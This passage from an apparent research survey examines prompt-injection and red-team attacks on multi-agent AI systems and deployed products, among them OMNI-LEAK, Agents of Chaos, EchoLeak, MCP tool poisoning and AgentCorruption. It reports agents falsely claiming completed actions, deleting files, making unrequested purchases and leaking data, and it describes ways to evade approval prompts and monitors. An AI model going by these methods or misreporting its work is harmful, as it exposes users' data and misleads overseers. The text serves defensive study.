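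Other experiments also count against a general preference for peers. In the trust games in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to humans than to other agents. Those models are now old, and sending money in a game differs from following an instruction. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents had to pay to check a partner's answers. They checked far less once the partner had a reliable record, but a single early mistake by the partner largely prevented this drop in checking. An attacker may therefore gain more by getting hostile text into an established agent's messages than by introducing a new agent.

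### What disappears when agents pass text on

An agent that works from a summary usually can't tell which parts a stranger wrote. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem when a system rewrites text in other ways, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found it inside single coding agents that summarise their own history to save space. These summaries have no field for the source of a note, so one copied from a project file looks the same as one from the user.

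Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, show how this can help an attacker steal data. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that could send email. The database had a public table of employee information and a private table of employees' social security numbers, which only privileged users could access. The attacker lacked this access, so the hostile text had to stay in the public table until a privileged user asked an ordinary question about a colleague. If the attack worked, the database agent read the text, fetched the social security numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to send them out, and the email agent sent them.

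The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times and counted an attack as successful only if the numbers reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of user questions per successful theft. The ranges cover three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
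| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 1,500 runs | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

Access controls did not stop the attack, because the database agent was working for someone with permission to see the data. The attack also made answers to users' questions less accurate. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of questions correctly without an attack and about 65% when given hostile text from an attacker who did not know the database's layout. Users might notice the wrong answers before anyone found the stolen data in the email log.

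Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the hostile text as suspicious, but this protected the system only if Claude could read that text. When Naik and colleagues used Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini for the other agents, the attacker needed only 6 to 16 questions per theft. The database agent had paraphrased the hostile instruction, and the version that reached the orchestrator was not obviously suspicious. When the models were swapped, the attack failed in four of six conditions and needed at least 84 questions in the other two. A company that mixes models therefore has reason to use the most resistant one where outside text enters the system. The five models tested are now out of date, so this comparison is more useful than the exact rates.

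A hand-off between agents can also lose the information that data is sensitive. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a scenario in which a shopping agent meets an error at checkout, a research agent finds false advice on a forum, and a file agent saves the user's session tokens and later uploads them to the attacker's site. By the time the upload request arrives, the file agent has lost the context in which it saved the tokens, and the request looks routine.

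Rewriting doesn't always help an attacker, since a summary that can remove a warning can also remove the instruction that makes the attack work. When Zhu and colleagues kept the final message the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes through the system showed a clear difference of 10 points or more. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. In one setting, the rate of protected actions based on false claims differed between two routes by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5. Nemotron showed no difference, and Llama showed a small one in the opposite direction.

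### Are groups weaker than single agents?

The OMNI-LEAK results are mixed on whether a full group of agents is easier to attack than a database agent alone. When the attacker did not know the database layout, stealing data from GPT-4.1 took 167 to 250 questions with the database agent alone and 34 to 56 with the full group. Attacks on the smaller o4-mini occasionally succeeded when it worked alone but never in the full group. The comparison is imperfect because a lone database agent can't send email, so the attacker's goal in that case was to copy the private data into the public table.

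Malla and Siby compared a single web agent with a group of agents, using the same model, tools and task. They tested attacks that steal passwords and session tokens, and one in which web pages make two agents delegate to each other until the run crashes. Each attack succeeded much more often against the group in at least one combination of model and settings, but the choice of model mattered most. The looping attack, which cannot work on a single agent, had an average success rate of 80% against groups using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time. Extra safety instructions generally helped the single agent more than the group.

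Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared 13 designs on browser, coding and desktop tasks. The attacker was a malicious user who openly asked for something harmful, so the study shows how splitting up a task affects refusals but provides little evidence about hostile web pages or messages. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

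| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one general agent | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists without an orchestrator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

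Most groups handled harmful tasks worse than the single agent, but no design was worst in every test. In the browser tests, specialists received small instructions, such as filling in a field, that looked harmless on their own. Without an orchestrator, every agent saw the whole request, and the group refused 78% of harmful tasks at the planning stage. The specialist groups were slightly better than the single agent at harmless browser tasks, so performance tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

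Newer or better-trained models completed few harmful browser tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7%. GPT-5.4 also completed none of the harmful coding tasks. The large increases came from GPT-4o and open models such as Qwen3-VL, whose rate rose from 9% working alone to 40% with two specialists. On desktop tasks, however, some designs raised the rate even for the stronger models. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4.

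### Diffusion of responsibility

Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialist groups do worse partly because no agent checks the whole task. Psychologists call a similar effect in people "diffusion of responsibility", where people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in teams of Claude agents. Nobody attacked the teams, and all the agents worked towards the same goals.

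In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below a limit, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's result on one task therefore doesn't predict how a team of that model will behave on another.

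Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or notice that it missed patients. When teams did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

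This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The attempted remedies are a more direct test. On the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the team's score by 26 points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap between the team and the single agent, nor did having agents review each other's work. A group chat helped some models. On the news task, the safety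 lead alone had uneven results, but adding the specification brought most models close to the single agent.

Diffusion of responsibility could also help a manipulated message succeed. In the four-agent example, the coding agent might notice that the extra step is unrelated to the payment library, but assume that the orchestrator had a reason for including it. The CrewAI agent that wrote warnings and still reported success behaved similarly. Missing information is a competing explanation, since an agent with one small task may be unable to see the harm. But when Hagag and colleagues let all agents see the full history, the results improved consistently in only one of six combinations of task and design.

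A safety lead might therefore help against attacks as well, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams. The lead would need to trace each instruction to its source, because a genuine message from the orchestrator could contain a hostile step that misleads it too. Its authority over the whole program would also make it a valuable target.

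## Red-team exercises on live groups of agents

Some red-team exercises target systems that are already running. The agents in them may have weeks of stored messages, contacts that no test designer chose, and a reputation among other agents. Benchmarks usually start every run from the same clean state, so they leave most of this out.

However, a running system is harder to measure. Testers rarely have an identical group of agents to leave alone as a control. They also tend to publish the attacks that worked without saying how many failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

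### Microsoft Research's network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, its principal, and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a request from its principal.

The agents posted in a public forum, sent each other direct messages, arranged meetings and traded goods. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited their use of tools. The agents had been talking to each other for weeks when the tests began.

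### A message that spread by itself

The testers sent one agent a message that presented the attack as a game. The message asked the agent to look up private data in its principal's wallet, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did this. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The loop used more than 100 model calls, at the expense of the victims' principals.

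Lee and Tiwari had already shown self-copying instructions spreading in simulations. The new result shows that such a message can also spread on a running platform, among agents that work for different people. Microsoft Research says none of its attacks could be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. That is true of the loop, but testing a single agent could have revealed that it would hand over wallet data when another agent asked.

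In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a later article from the same laboratory, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) put the number of agents reached at more than 100. The original report uses that figure for the size of the platform and the number of model calls, so six is the safer count of agents reached. Huang and colleagues also write that even GPT-5 struggled on the network, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in an earlier simulated marketplace. The models, attacks and setting all differed, so the contrast doesn't show that a network makes a strong model weaker.

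OpenAI has since found similar messages in simulations. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, the company disclosed in September 2026 that agents had copied hostile instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tool calls and plans to train future models against such copying.

### A request in another agent's words

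In another test, the target agent held its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker asked a second agent to help the target settle in, find out about its setup and report back. The attacker never contacted the target. The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which did not mention the attacker. Over five messages the target disclosed all four items, and the second agent passed them on.

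The attacker did not have to ask for the rewriting. The messages to the target contained only polite questions from a colleague, so a monitor that searches for known hostile text would probably find nothing in them. In the OMNI-LEAK experiments, a database agent's paraphrase similarly made a hostile instruction look less suspicious to the orchestrator.

Microsoft Research saw the same pattern elsewhere on the platform. Some agents sent the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages, in one case within seconds. Others forwarded false security alerts to their principals, which let the attacker reach people as well as agents.

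### Three accounts that vouched for each other

The testers also registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Security researchers call the use of several false identities a Sybil attack.

Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps and message counts. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where it could influence everything the agent did later. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, although the system logs did not support this.

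Checking the claim with others, normally a sensible precaution, helped the attacker here because the only contacts listed in the messages for confirmation were the attacker's own accounts. Asking the agent's principal would have avoided the problem.

In a related smear campaign, a manipulated agent posted a false accusation that drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and nothing in the activity linked the post to the attacker.

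### One agent's log and the whole network's

The table sets out what an investigator could expect to find in the three attacks on private data, based on Microsoft Research's descriptions.

| Attack | One victim's log | Logs of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading message | A request from another agent, a wallet lookup, an outgoing message with the data and a forwarded request | The first sender, the path through six agents and back, and the total number of model calls |
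| Relay through an intermediary | Friendly questions from a colleague, and the answers | The attacker's request to the intermediary before the questions, and the report to the attacker afterwards |
| False corroboration | Three messages about the same audit, and a reply with private details | The same three accounts approaching other agents with the same story |

A victim's log is enough to detect the self-spreading message, since a stranger's request leads directly to a wallet lookup and an outgoing copy of the data. Finding the source and the other victims requires the network's logs.

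Microsoft Research says that no single agent can see the pattern in the relay. This is true of the target, but the intermediary's log would contain the attacker's request, the questions, the answers and the final report. An investigator who started with the target would need to know to check that log. With two intermediaries in a row, no agent's log would contain the whole chain.

Microsoft Research recommends measures including provenance logs and limits on forwarding. It could examine all the messages because it ran the platform, but companies whose agents deal with outsiders see fewer of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an attack can enter from another organisation's agent along a path that the receiving organisation can neither see nor control.

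### Resistance that spread

Some agents resisted the false audit. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Another, instructed only in general terms to protect its principal's data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. A third wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the same norms before anyone attacked them.

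The repeated language is good evidence that the manifesto influenced the refusals. The size of the effect is unknown because Microsoft Research doesn't report the number of refusals before and after the post, and there was no comparison group of agents who hadn't seen it. Popular posts can also spread bad judgements. During the smear campaign, an agent that called the accusations a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

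Similar behaviour has appeared without testers on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) cites a study by Manik and Wang in which 18.4% of posts contained language that encouraged other agents to act. Many of these posts may be harmless, so the figure is not a rate of attacks. Posts the study classed as risky drew more norm-enforcing replies, but *Got a Secret?* (2026), drawing on several studies of the site, describes this enforcement as inconsistent.

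### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with a group of six agents for two weeks and try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had an owner, a separate virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord, where it could talk to people and other agents. The agents also managed email accounts, and they could run commands without restrictions on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. People prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because the timers meant to activate them often failed, so this group was less autonomous than Microsoft's.

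#### Disclosure of private data

Several agents gave private data to people other than their owners. One researcher claimed to be short of time and persuaded an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Ash then supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

In another test, the researchers planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank details and medical information in a mailbox managed by an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A monitor could have found the number by checking the reply, but not by looking for sensitive terms in the request alone.

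An agent could also reject an impersonator in one channel and then trust the same account in another. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID against the name and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the researcher administrative access. An investigator would need the logs of both channels to see that the same account had just failed an identity check.

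#### Influence between agents

The clearest case of influence between agents involved a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and to store a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful instructions. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked.

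Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. They don't report that Jarvis followed the document's instructions, so the case shows only that a hostile document spread, not that a second agent was compromised. Jarvis's log would contain only a link from a fellow agent. To find the attacker, an investigator would have to trace the link back to Ash and then check who had edited the document.

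In another test, a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Limits on actions had stopped Microsoft's loop within minutes, but an exchange this slow might never reach such limits.

#### Agents that held firm

One agent refused to publish a fake system notice containing hidden instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. It decoded the hidden text and recognised an exfiltration attempt. It also refused when a researcher put similar instructions in an image. Jarvis, which had disclosed its owner's emails, refused to alter them directly on the mail server.

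The Claude agents Doug and Mira both rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the supposedly stolen accounts. An impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

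Doug and Mira gave a better example of cooperation when a researcher asked each of them separately to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. Later, the agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both and warned Mira, which agreed to stop complying. Neither agent's messages with the researcher revealed that the other was also a target.

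These cases don't show that the Claude agents were safer than the Kimi agents. Doug and Mira carried out most of the other tasks that strangers gave them, and the researchers did not try the same attacks on every agent.

The exercise also shows why investigators should not rely on an agent's own account of events. Ash reported that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. Ash had instead deleted its own email setup.

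### A year of tests on deployed agents

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises twelve months of red-team work on agents already in use. Testers most consistently exploited human approval, the requirement that a person agree before an agent takes a risky step.

Some people received so many approval requests that they granted them out of habit. In other systems, the model decided when to ask for approval, and testers could influence that decision. Testers also achieved harmful results through a series of steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In several exercises, outside content led to data theft or access to further systems without human involvement after the agent started.

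Even when a person reviews a request, the description may be misleading if the agent wrote it. In the four-agent example, the mail agent might ask the employee to approve "the report to the team leader" when the tool call also contains an outside address. Microsoft recommends generating the description from the tool call, which would show both addresses, though the employee would still have to notice that one was wrong. Microsoft also recommends fixed rules for when to ask for approval, separate approval for each part of a combined action, and alerts for unusual numbers of requests.

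Approval would probably do little against the relay attack, because the intermediary only asked a colleague some friendly questions. Requiring approval for every such message would produce the same fatigue that testers exploited.

Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way into a system. Testers often combined it with false entries in the agent's memory, so that one success could affect later sessions. They also misled agents gradually over a long session, without any single step looking unusual. Detecting this required a monitor that compared behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems lacked. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's tools or design, which agents often revealed when testers asked.

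The update adds a category for attacks in which a compromised agent lies to an orchestrator about its identity or permissions. Microsoft doesn't say how often its testers saw these attacks, although it describes the frequency of approval bypass as "very high" and that of injection and memory poisoning as "high".

### What case studies can establish

A single successful attack proves that the attack is possible on that system, but not that it usually works, because even an attack with a low success rate will probably work at least once if testers try it often enough. Shapira and colleagues say that they did not set out to estimate failure rates and did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

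Microsoft's test of a self-spreading message can't be used to calculate a minimum compliance rate for the platform, although the compliance of all six agents makes it look like stronger evidence. If the testers had chosen six agents at random and tested each one separately with the same message, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 60% of the platform's agents would comply. But Microsoft Research doesn't explain how it chose the group or say whether earlier messages had failed, and the agents were links in one chain.

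Microsoft's frequency labels have a similar problem because they come without counts. Testers have good reason to reuse techniques that worked before, so a method can be common in red-team reports but rare among real attackers.

The findings the exercises share are more useful than any of their numbers. Agents based on GPT, Kimi and Claude models all followed requests from strangers who gave an ordinary-sounding reason, and agents in both live groups passed an attacker's material to other agents without being compromised in any technical sense. But two of the three accounts come from Microsoft, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unusually broad access to their machines. The findings apply best to agents that accept messages from strangers and can reach private data.

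A system that survives a red-team exercise may still be vulnerable, because testers try only the attacks they think of. Huang and colleagues used a language model to generate about 30,000 strange negotiating tactics from Wikipedia articles. In 1,000 rounds of a simulated market without these tactics, GPT-5.1 made only mutually beneficial deals. When buyers used the tactics, it sometimes sold at a loss.

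To measure the effect of memory and reputation, researchers would need to run the same agents with and without them and count every attempt. *Got a Secret?* comes closer to such a controlled test by simulating a community of agents. Under social pressure, some agents leaked sensitive details despite instructions to remove them. In one case, which the paper presents as extreme, an agent disclosed sensitive details in 27 of its 29 texts after seeing others share freely.

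## Flaws and attacks reported in deployed products

Reports about products in everyday use describe flaws that researchers demonstrated, attacks by criminals, and leaks that no attacker caused, though headlines often call all three attacks. A demonstrated flaw proves that a theft was possible, but the researchers have often built the system they attacked. A criminal attack proves that someone thought the method worth trying, though the victim may never learn exactly how it worked. An accidental leak shows what an agent does with its access when nobody is trying to trick it.

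### A poisoned tool description

An agent connected to an MCP server receives the descriptions of all the server's tools, including ones it never uses. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, showed that an attacker could put instructions in these descriptions. Its researchers connected Cursor, a program for writing code with an agent, to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description also told the agent to read two files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra parameter. One file held the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which can include credentials, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote machines.

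Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the approval window showed a shortened version that hid the stolen data. A full log would have exposed the theft, since adding two numbers doesn't require reading a private key.

In a second demonstration, a tool description from one server made the agent send all emails to the attacker through another server's trusted mail tool. The malicious tool did not have to run, so an investigator who looked only at tool calls would have seen the mail tool sending to a strange address, with nothing to connect it to the other server.

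No single patch could remove the weakness, because an agent has to read a tool's description to know what the tool does. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description, asking for approval again whenever it changes, and keeping servers from influencing each other's tools. Under the MCP specification, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which leaves each program that connects to a server responsible for the protection.

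### EchoLeak

Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, documents and chats, and published it in June 2025 as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions.

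Copilot then wrote an image link that contained sensitive data, and the employee's browser sent the data out by trying to load the image. The employee did not have to click on anything. An attacker could have obtained whatever Copilot had retrieved for that employee.

The attack would leave an unusual email in the mailbox and a link with a long address in Copilot's answer. The browser's request was harder to spot because it went through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact, so a filter that blocked only unknown addresses would have let it through.

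Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Customers did not have to install anything, which is an advantage of a hosted product over a protocol like MCP. But they could do little to check Microsoft's statement, because Microsoft held most of the relevant records.

### Hidden turns in a conversation between agents

Both of those attacks needed only one agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack, which it calls agent session smuggling, between two agents connected through the A2A protocol. A2A lets agents converse over several turns, so an agent that receives a task can ask questions before it answers. A malicious agent can use those turns to manipulate the agent that gave it the task.

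The researchers built a financial assistant, which served the user, and a malicious research assistant. The user asked the financial assistant for an investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking questions before answering. In its replies, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The user then received the briefing as expected.

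In the second demonstration, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. This version assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from the first attack.

The financial assistant's log contained the whole exchange. Between the news request and the final answer, it had 17 rows of calls and responses in the first demonstration and four in the second, including one that recorded the purchase. An investigator would therefore need only the victim's log, unlike in Microsoft's relay attack, where the attacker's request was in an intermediary's log. The user would probably have noticed nothing, because an ordinary chat window shows only the final answer.

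Unit 42 says A2A itself has no vulnerability and any protocol with a memory of the conversation would carry the same risk. There was therefore no patch. Unit 42 recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, and that the hiring agent compare each incoming message with the original task. It also recommends signed agent cards, though it concedes a signature doesn't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

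Comparing requests with the original task would work better for detecting the share purchase than the questions. Buying shares has little to do with a request for news, but a research assistant could have good reason to ask what the user already owns. Unit 42 had not seen the technique in real attacks and gives no success rate for its demonstrations.

### AgentCorruption

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on the cloud platform AWS. On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack on it that started from one publicly reachable agent and gained access to all the others in the same account and region.

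AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, where a local service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's execution role, the set of permissions that determines what it can do on AWS. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a simple agent that the researchers built with a standard tool for web requests. They asked it in chat to fetch these credentials and send them to their server, and it did.

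The credentials also worked from outside AgentCore, so the rest of the attack didn't depend on persuading a model. AWS's default role gave access to more than the one agent, so the researchers could list the other agents, download their source code, read their users' private conversations, retrieve stored API keys and call agents meant only for internal use. The attack stayed within one customer's account, as the text of Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) makes clear, although its headline refers to every agent in a region.

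The researchers also changed other agents' long-term memory. The false entries made an agent fetch new instructions from an outside address before every reply. Stolen credentials expire after some hours, but a false memory can keep working after the attacker has lost access.

This last step resembles cross-agent message injection, but the attacker used the first agent's permissions to write directly to the other agents' memories, and the first agent never sent them a message. A record of only the messages between agents would therefore not show how the attack spread from one to the next.

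The clearest trace in the first agent's log would be a chat request for its credentials, followed by a web request that sent them out. The later steps would appear in the cloud account's records. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that AWS's audit service records calls to agents with the caller's identity, the time and the source address. The recorded identity would belong to a genuine agent, so the best clue would probably be a call from an address where that agent doesn't run.

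Cornelißen gives Zenity's account of what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can read the credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 14 February | AWS introduces a stricter version of the credential service for newly deployed agents |
| 25 February | AWS says it is working on the cause; the role is unchanged |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
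| 22 June | Zenity tests again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds that the role can no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve stored secrets |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes the attack |

Zenity knows only that AWS narrowed the role sometime between the last two tests. The February change made the credentials harder to obtain with a simple web request, but the narrower role does more to limit the damage, because it restricts what an attacker can do with the credentials however they were obtained. An organisation that copied the old permissions into its own role will keep those permissions until it removes them.

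### Whether a dangerous default is a vulnerability

AWS disputes that AgentCorruption is a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told two news outlets the research described "expected and documented behavior". AWS's documentation partly supports this. *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, written while the service was in preview, warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can read the role's credentials. AWS also makes customers responsible for agents' permissions and for preventing prompt injection.

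AWS added the warning that the default roles were meant for development and testing, not production, after Unit 42 separately reported that the roles were too broad. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* similarly describes AWS as responding to that report that the design worked as intended but was unfit for production. The behaviour was documented by the time AWS defended it, but part of that documentation was added only after Unit 42's report.

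Zenity attributes the failure to the platform, because any tool that can send data out can reach the credentials. Its argument is strongest for the default role, because customers who want a working agent quickly will often accept the default permissions, and a warning in the documentation protects only those who read and follow it. AWS's decision to narrow the role also suggests that it saw room for improvement, whatever it called the problem.

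Following AWS's guidance would have prevented most of the damage. AWS advises that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can call the agent. For a public chatbot, those people are strangers, so the role should allow almost nothing.

AWS treated a related pair of flaws differently. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found a way to use a specially written package name to run commands in AgentCore's code-execution tool and expose the credentials of its role. The name could come from a user, from untrusted content an agent processed, or from a file in someone else's code repository. AWS patched the flaw, BeyondTrust found a way around the patch, and AWS patched it again. Both flaws have CVE numbers and a severity score of 7.3 out of 10.

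The theft required a vulnerable version of AWS's software, input an attacker could influence, and a tool with a role attached. BeyondTrust noted that the attacker's later activity could look like normal use in AWS's logs. As with AgentCorruption, the damage depended on the role's permissions.

Security teams use CVE numbers to find out which of their systems need attention, so a company that relies on them would have learned about the faulty package check but not about the default role, which exposed many more agents. Spcnet.it found no CVE number for AgentCorruption. It also says nobody has observed criminals using the attack, but it doesn't name a source for that.

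In one AgentCore set-up, several agents run on the same instance, and AWS warns that each can read the others' credentials. It advises customers not to run agents with different permissions in the same session. In the four-agent example, that would mean running the research agent, which reads strangers' web pages, in a separate session from the coding agent.

### Attacks by criminals

The best-documented thefts involve software developers, whose computers hold many credentials. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. On each infected computer, their program looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and told them to search for files that might contain secrets. It then uploaded the results to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

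GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, counted 2,349 distinct credentials in these uploads. The count covers what the attackers published, some of which ordinary code in the same program had collected without an agent's help, so it is a better measure of the size of the theft than of how useful the agents were. The attack needed no hidden instructions because the malicious program was already running on the computer and could send the agents prompts as if it were the user.

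An attack on Cline in February 2026 is closer to the pattern in the four-agent example. Cline makes a coding agent, and it used another agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could post on its public project page. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use a malicious bug report to take over the sorting agent and reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline closed the entry point soon after Khan published the finding, but eight days after publication, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline.

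That version had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, some possibly by automated systems. It installed OpenClaw, the agent program from *Agents of Chaos*, on users' computers without asking them. The download count doesn't show that anyone lost data. Khan believes that another person found and reused his test of the flaw. If so, a researcher's test was turned into a real attack within days. Closing the entry point isn't enough, because a token stolen earlier keeps working until its owner cancels it.

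The counterfeit mail tool in MITRE's catalogue was a real attack too. It worked properly for fifteen versions before its publisher added the hidden recipient. Invariant Labs had warned a few months earlier that an MCP server could change its behaviour after users had approved it. Reading the tool's description would not have revealed this change, which was in the code.

Evidence of criminals' plans is easier to find than evidence of their success. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This indicates that the developers expect to use or sell the tools, but not how many agents the tools have deceived or whether they work against current models.

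Security companies' detection counts need similar care because they cover only what a product flagged among the company's own customers. They can include researchers' tests and harmless text that looked suspicious, and they omit attacks the product missed. A rising count may mean more attacks, more customers or a more sensitive detector. Few of these counts record whether an agent obeyed the flagged text, which matters most for judging theft.

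### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, gave attackers many agents to target. Early in 2026, researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway examined almost 20,000 posts and found that 506, about 2.6%, contained instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read them. Manik and Wang counted a much broader category, posts that encouraged action.

The 2.6% is a share of posts, not a success rate. An agent might have ignored the instructions, and some authors may have been joking or running experiments. The posts show that people attempted message injection between agents in public, outside any arranged test. A person can tell an agent what to post, so it is unclear whether an injected post came from an attacker, a compromised agent or an owner who wanted to see what would happen.

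The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. The database contained about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages included API keys for other services. Anyone who found the database could have taken over an agent's account or changed existing posts.

An attacker could therefore have put hostile text into a post by an agent that others already trusted. The post would still have carried that agent's name, and an agent reading it would have had no way to tell that it had been altered. Moltbook closed the database within hours of Wiz's report. The 1.5 million figure is the number of tokens exposed, not the number stolen, and only about 17,000 people owned the agents the tokens belonged to.

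### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose a credential while trying to do what its user asked. Udinmwen (2026) reported such a case in November in *'I leaked secrets'*. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed working passwords. According to the report, the assistant leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system and repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

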